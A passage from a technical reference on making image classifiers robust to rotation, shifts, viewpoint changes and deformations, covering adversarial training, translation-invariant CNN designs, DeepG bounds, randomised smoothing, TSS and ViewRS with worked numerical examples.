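Training against camera movement is harder because the program needs a three-dimensional model of each object to draw it from a new angle. *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* puts a search like ViewFool's inside the training loop:

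choose W to minimise the sum over objects of max over p of (average loss over viewpoints drawn from p) + λ · H(p)

As in ViewFool, p is a cloud of viewpoints and H measures how spread out it is. The method works as follows:

1. Build a neural radiance field for each of 1,000 synthetic objects, ten from each of 100 ImageNet classes. Keep one object per class for testing.
2. For each of the other 900, search for harmful viewpoints and describe them with 15 bell curves instead of ViewFool's one, so that the cloud can cover several separate regions.
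3. In each later round of training, update the search for only one object per class, which saves most of the time.
4. Draw viewpoints from the clouds, sometimes using the cloud of another object in the same class. Sofas, for instance, tend to share their harmful angles.
5. Mix the rendered pictures with ordinary ImageNet photographs, at a ratio of 1 to 32, and train on both.

*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the same work, reports that the search runs about 160 times as fast as ViewFool. The table gives accuracy on photographs and on renderings from harmful viewpoints.

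| Added to the training data | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, harmful viewpoints | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, harmful viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| Renderings from ordinary viewpoints | 85.76% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 46.48% |
| Renderings from random viewpoints | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
| Renderings from harmful viewpoints | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

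The two middle rows help explain the gain. For ResNet-50, about ten of the 51 points come simply from training on rendered pictures. Using random viewpoints adds another 14, and choosing harmful viewpoints adds 26. Accuracy on photographs barely changes.

The test objects were new to the networks but belonged to familiar classes. This result clearly improves on Alcorn and colleagues' experiment, in which training on 30 objects helped little with unfamiliar ones. Using 900 objects instead of 30 probably explains much of the difference.

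Gains on real pictures were smaller. On videos of everyday objects, the trained ResNet-50 improved by 5.5 points for cameras, 3.2 for computers and at most 1.4 for mugs, chairs and shoes. The videos' viewpoints weren't chosen to fool a network, so there was less room to improve. On ImageNet-V, the fixed collection of harmful viewpoints, the network's accuracy rose from 28.15% to 38.96%.

The paper also reports that its trained vision transformer scored 75.49% on a larger collection, ImageNet-V+, where the best of 40 other models scored 29.37%. I would give this comparison little weight because ImageNet-V+ shows 1,000 synthetic objects from the same 100 classes, apparently the same objects that supplied the training data.

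### Building the symmetry into the network

Instead of teaching a network to ignore position, a developer can try to make position irrelevant by design. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, distinguish two properties. With f for a network or one of its layers and g for a movement, they are

equivariant: f(g(x)) = g(f(x))

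invariant: f(g(x)) = f(x)

When a picture moves, the output of an equivariant layer moves with it, while the output of an invariant classifier stays the same. A convolutional layer is nearly equivariant to shifts because it slides one small filter across the picture and records the response at each position in a grid called a feature map. If a wheel moves ten pixels to the right, so do the responses to it.

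Older networks such as VGG-16 then lose this property. Their last layers give every position in the feature map its own weight, so they can learn that wheels belong at the bottom left. Global average pooling avoids this by replacing each feature map with its average, which doesn't depend on where the responses are.

Alabau-Bosque and colleagues made this change to VGG-16 and tested it on 160 ImageNet classes with shifts of up to 50 pixels. The original network lost an average of nine points of accuracy relative to centred pictures, and two of the three modified versions lost five or six. The third, which preserves more structural information from the feature maps, also lost nine. The simplest version had slightly higher average accuracy than the original (66.4% against 64%), despite having only 82,080 trainable weights instead of 5.2 million.

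The loss is not zero because average pooling does not make the network exactly invariant. One reason is sampling, since networks shrink their feature maps between layers, often by keeping only the largest value in each pair of neighbours. The table shows the effect on a short row of responses as the row shifts to the right.

| Shift | Row | Largest of each pair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 1, 0 | 1.33 |
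| 1 | 0, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 3, 1, 0 | 0, 3, 1 | 1.33 |

At a shift of one, the 3 and the 1 fall into the same pair and the 1 disappears. At a shift of two, the pairs line up as before. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found this pattern in a small network trained on MNIST digits. Its accuracy peaked when the shift was a multiple of the pooling size (they used 2, 3 and 4) and dropped in between. VGG-16 halves its feature maps five times, so only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels line up all the pairs again.

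The other reason is that a filter at the border of the picture reaches past it, and most networks fill the missing positions with zeros. For example, a filter that adds up three neighbouring values turns a row with a single bright pixel in the middle, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, into 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, which adds up to 3. If the pixel is at the left edge, the output is 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, which adds up to 2. The average of the output therefore depends on whether the pixel is near an edge.

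The five-point loss doesn't include the effect of pushing part of an object out of view, which a shift can do in ordinary use. To avoid black stripes, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tiled copies of each picture and moved the frame across them, so whatever left on one side came back on the other. Their figures are also averages over all shifts, whereas an attacker would choose the worst one for each picture.

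Average pooling does not protect against rotation. As Alabau-Bosque and colleagues had expected, all the versions of VGG-16 they tested lost accuracy steadily as the image was rotated from 0 to 20 degrees.

One way to make any network invariant to rotation is to run it on several rotated copies of a picture and average the outputs. With copies at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the average is exactly invariant to right-angle turns of a square picture, because each turn produces the same four copies in a different order. A 45-degree turn produces four new copies, so invariance is no longer guaranteed. With 36 copies, ten degrees apart, a 10-degree turn produces almost the same set, but interpolation and lost corners cause small differences, and the network runs 36 times per picture.

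Invariance also has to suit the task. As with the upside-down 6, a guarantee that the answer stays the same doesn't make it correct.

In *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers*, Schmidt, Siegl and colleagues (2025) note that strict invariance takes more computation and memory, and requires constraints that are hard to engineer for complicated sets of transformations. They prefer to straighten the picture first, using the spatial transformer described at the start of this reference. An unrestricted spatial transformer can learn useless transformations, such as squashing the picture into a line, so their version predicts rotation, scale, shear and shift separately and keeps each within limits. They report better accuracy on transformed pictures of insects and medical images, but concede that the method has no mathematical guarantee. The part that chooses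 the angle is itself a neural network, so an attacker may be able to fool it.

### Bounding every pixel

A certificate has to cover every angle in a range, and there are infinitely many. DeepG, a method from 2019, handles a whole interval of angles at once by enclosing the value of each pixel between two straight lines. If p(θ) is a pixel's value after a rotation by θ, the lines satisfy

A·θ + B ≤ p(θ) ≤ A′·θ + B′

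for every θ in the interval. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, explain how DeepG finds the lower line:

1. Rotate the picture to several sample angles, and find the line that stays below all the sampled values with the smallest average gap.
2. Compute a limit L on how fast the gap between the pixel and the line can change per degree.
3. Cut the interval into pieces. Within a piece, the gap is at least its value in the middle minus L times half the width of the piece.
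4. Split the piece with the lowest bound, and repeat until the pieces are small enough. Then lower the line by the amount that the worst remaining piece requires.

Suppose a pixel has the values 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 at 0, 1 and 2 degrees. The line 0.20 + 0.10θ lies on or below all three, but it may be too high between them. If the pixel is 0.24 at half a degree, where the line is 0.25, the gap (pixel minus line) is −0.01. If the gap changes by at most L = 0.2 per degree, it is at least −0.01 − 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.11 between 0 and 1 degree. If the same bound holds between 1 and 2 degrees, lowering the line by 0.11 keeps it on or below the pixel's value across the whole interval. Dividing the interval into smaller pieces would allow a smaller correction.

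GeoRobust uses similar reasoning, but it would need a limit on how fast the whole network's output changes, and it can only estimate one from the points it has tried. DeepG needs such a limit only for the rotated pixels, and it can calculate one because the formulas for rotation and interpolation are known.

The next step passes the bounds through the network, layer by layer. Suppose that between 0 and 2 degrees, two pixels have the values 0.2 + 0.1θ and 0.5 + 0.1θ, and the network subtracts the second from the first. The result is always −0.3. Using only the ranges, 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.7, would widen this to anything from −0.5 to −0.1. Bounds written in terms of θ avoid much of this widening, which otherwise grows with every layer.

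The certificate holds if the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label. If "truck" scores at least 1.5 and nothing else can score more than 1.1, no angle in the interval changes the answer. If those bounds are instead 1.2 and 1.4, the method proves nothing, although it may still be true that no angle changes the answer.

Dividing the range into smaller intervals and certifying each one tightens the bounds. For rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, half-degree intervals give 120 cases. Adding horizontal and vertical shifts of up to 3 pixels, in steps of a tenth of a pixel, raises the number of cases to 432,000.

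Speed therefore limits what anyone can certify in practice. According to Cohen and colleagues, the earlier tool FGV was fast but gave loose bounds, while PWL was very precise but worked poorly on large networks. Their own tool, Super-DeepG, replaces DeepG's step-by-step optimisation with fixed formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for many pixels and angles at once. They report the same precision at up to 526 times the speed, enough to cut nearly nine hours to a minute. They also obtained certificates on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, for networks that had no special training against rotation. Among the certificate methods described here, this is the main advance of 2025 and 2026. It makes proofs much faster but does not extend them to a new kind of movement.

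An attacker can use the same mathematics. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses DeepG to prove that every transformation in a region fools a network, so the attack still works if the picture turns or shifts a little more than planned.

### Voting with a proof

DeepG's bounds become looser as networks get deeper. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the network's outputs. Much like Engstrom and colleagues' vote, it classifies many randomly moved copies of a picture and returns the most common label. It also uses the vote shares to calculate how far an attacker would have to move the picture to change the result.

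Suppose the random angles follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The leading label gets a share p_A of the votes, and the runner-up gets p_B. If the attacker's angle simply adds to the random one, the answer can't change for any rotation smaller than

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 10 degrees, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1,

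r = 5 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 12.8 degrees

The worst case is a network that is right at all angles below 12.8 degrees and wrong at all others. When the random angles are centred on zero, 90% of them fall below that boundary. If the attacker turns the picture by 12.8 degrees, the centre moves to the boundary and the vote is tied. Any other network with the same vote shares withstands at least as much rotation.

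Ruan and colleagues also give the result for angles drawn evenly between −β and β instead of from a bell curve. The radius is then β(p_A − p_B). An even spread with the same standard deviation of 10 degrees has β = 17.3, which gives a radius of 13.9 degrees in this example, slightly more than the bell curve gives. If the vote is 99% to 1%, however, the bell curve gives 23.3 degrees, compared with only 17.0 for the even spread, which can never certify more than β.

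In practice, the exact vote shares are unknown because the program can classify only a limited number of copies. *Position* (2025) therefore uses a lower confidence bound for p_A and an upper one for p_B in its version of the formula. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the same label, the true share is above about 0.87 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius shrinks from 12.8 to about 11 degrees. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies certifies no more than about 25 degrees. This guarantee has a small chance of error, whereas DeepG's has none. Cohen and colleagues reject smoothing for aircraft systems because of that chance.

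The guarantee also applies to the vote, not to the underlying network, so it does not hold if a developer certifies the vote but then classifies each picture only once to save time.

### When two rotations don't add up

The formula assumes that the attacker's rotation followed by a random one equals a single rotation by the sum of the two angles. This is true in geometry but not for digital images, because each rotation interpolates the pixels again.

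A shift is the simplest example of the problem. Moving the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 half a pixel to the right gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, and moving it another half pixel gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. A single shift by one pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Similarly, two rotations of 15 degrees leave a blurrier picture than one of 30, and the first rotation may already have pushed the corners out of the frame.

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, short for transformation-specific smoothing, therefore separate two kinds of transformation. They call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some other parameter. Their examples include changes of brightness, Gaussian blur and shifts, and for these they smooth over the parameter itself. (For shifts, the condition holds exactly if the picture moves by whole pixels and re-enters on the other side.) Rotation and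 scaling fail the test, so TSS takes a different route:

1. Choose many angles across the range, and rotate the picture to each.
2. At each chosen angle, add random noise to the pixel values, classify many noisy copies and count the votes. The radius formula then gives the total change in pixel values, measured in the ℓ2 norm, that can't alter the answer.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the ℓ2 distance between the picture at any angle in the range and the picture at the nearest chosen angle. This takes further sampling between the chosen angles and a limit on how fast the pixels can change between samples.
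4. If that distance is always below the radius, and the answer is correct at every chosen angle, the certificate covers the whole range.

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the votes are again 90% to 10%, the radius is 0.64. Every angle is then safe if the rotated picture never differs by more than 0.4 from the nearest chosen one. The method works because rotating a picture is equivalent to adding a grid of numbers to it. That change is far too large for a noise certificate to cover when the rotation is 30 degrees, but small enough when it is a tiny fraction of a degree.

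Li and colleagues certified 30.4% of ImageNet pictures against every rotation of up to 30 degrees. For each of these, the vote gives the correct label at every angle in the range, subject to a small chance of sampling error. The other 69.6% include pictures that the system misclassifies even without rotation, pictures that it would misclassify at some angle in the range, and pictures that it would classify correctly at every angle but that the method couldn't certify.

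For comparison, Engstrom and colleagues' worst-of-10 network scored 61.06% against a grid of rotations over the same range. The difference of about 31 points suggests how much uncertainty a grid search leaves and how much accuracy is lost by requiring a proof, but only roughly, because the two figures come from different networks.

### Certificates for flow fields

A flow field moves each pixel separately, so it has no single angle to divide into intervals. A program can instead bound each pixel's value directly. For example, if a row has values 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and each pixel's source position can move by up to 0.3 pixels, the second value can rise to 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.32 and the third can fall to 0.48. A verifier can then pass these ranges through the network as it does for a rotation.

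The ranges allow combinations of pixel values that a natural warp wouldn't produce. For the second pixel to reach 0.32 while the third falls to 0.48, their source positions have to move 0.3 pixels towards each other. A smooth flow can't do that, because it moves neighbouring pixels by nearly the same amount. A certificate against smooth flows can therefore prove more by excluding such combinations. Ruoss, Baader and colleagues did this in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* by adding constraints between neighbouring displacements to the ranges for single pixels.

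Smoothing can cover deformations too. Ruan and colleagues describe DeformRS, which adds random numbers to a deformation's parameters and applies the two radius formulas above. If the parameters are the pixel displacements, the bell-curve radius limits the square root of the sum of their squares. On a 32-by-32 picture, a radius of 0.5 pixels would allow one pixel to move by half a pixel, but if all 1,024 moved equally, each could move only about 0.016 pixels. A certificate for a deformation with few parameters, such as an angle and a scale, can therefore cover much larger movements than one for free flows.

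As Ruan and colleagues present it, DeformRS adds the attacker's parameters to the random ones and then interpolates the original picture only once, which makes the addition exact. A system under attack, however, receives a picture that the attacker has already warped and resampled, and its own random warps resample it again. The proof doesn't strictly cover this case without a limit on the extra error from resampling twice, like the one TSS calculates.

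### From a rotated picture to a rotated object

A certificate for image rotation covers the copies that a program makes by rotating one picture. The closest real counterpart is a camera rolling about its line of sight, but the match is only approximate. The rolled camera takes a new photograph, with its own noise and with real scenery where the program would leave black corners, and the proof does not cover those differences.

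The certificate is less useful when an object turns while the camera stays still. If a road sign hangs crooked on its post, the sign is rotated but the street behind it isn't, and rotating the whole picture can't produce that image. The certificate provides no guarantee when a bus turns to show its side.

With ViewRS, Ruan and colleagues try to certify a classifier against changes of viewpoint. ViewRS replaces interpolation with a neural radiance field, draws the object from many random camera positions around a given viewpoint, counts the classifier's votes and applies the bell-curve formula to the six camera parameters. The proof therefore applies to the object as the radiance field draws it, including any errors. ViewRS also needs this three-dimensional model to produce the random views, so it can't certify an answer for an unfamiliar bus from a single photograph. It is better suited to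 testing a classifier on scanned objects than to defending a working camera.

They summarise each classifier by its average certified radius, which can hide large differences between objects. If half the objects have a radius of 0.4 and the other half have none, the average is 0.2, the same as if every object had 0.2. The radius also combines three angles and three distances in one number, so its meaning for a real camera depends on how the method scales them.

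Proofs about three-dimensional rotation are easier when the data contain three-dimensional positions. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) extends DeepG to networks that process point clouds, which are lists of points on an object's surface, often recorded by a laser scanner. Rotation, twisting and tapering each move the points by a known formula, so the method can bound their coordinates directly. But a scanner records only the side of the object that faces it, so rotating the recorded points doesn't add the points that a new scan would capture on the other side.

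For systems that estimate position, the certificate has to prove that the estimate changes correctly with the image. Cohen and colleagues want to verify networks that find runways, but they check the condition used for classifiers, that the label stays the same. A roll moves the runway's corners in the picture, so a useful proof would show that, at every roll angle, the predicted corners stay within a few pixels of the true corners in the rolled image.
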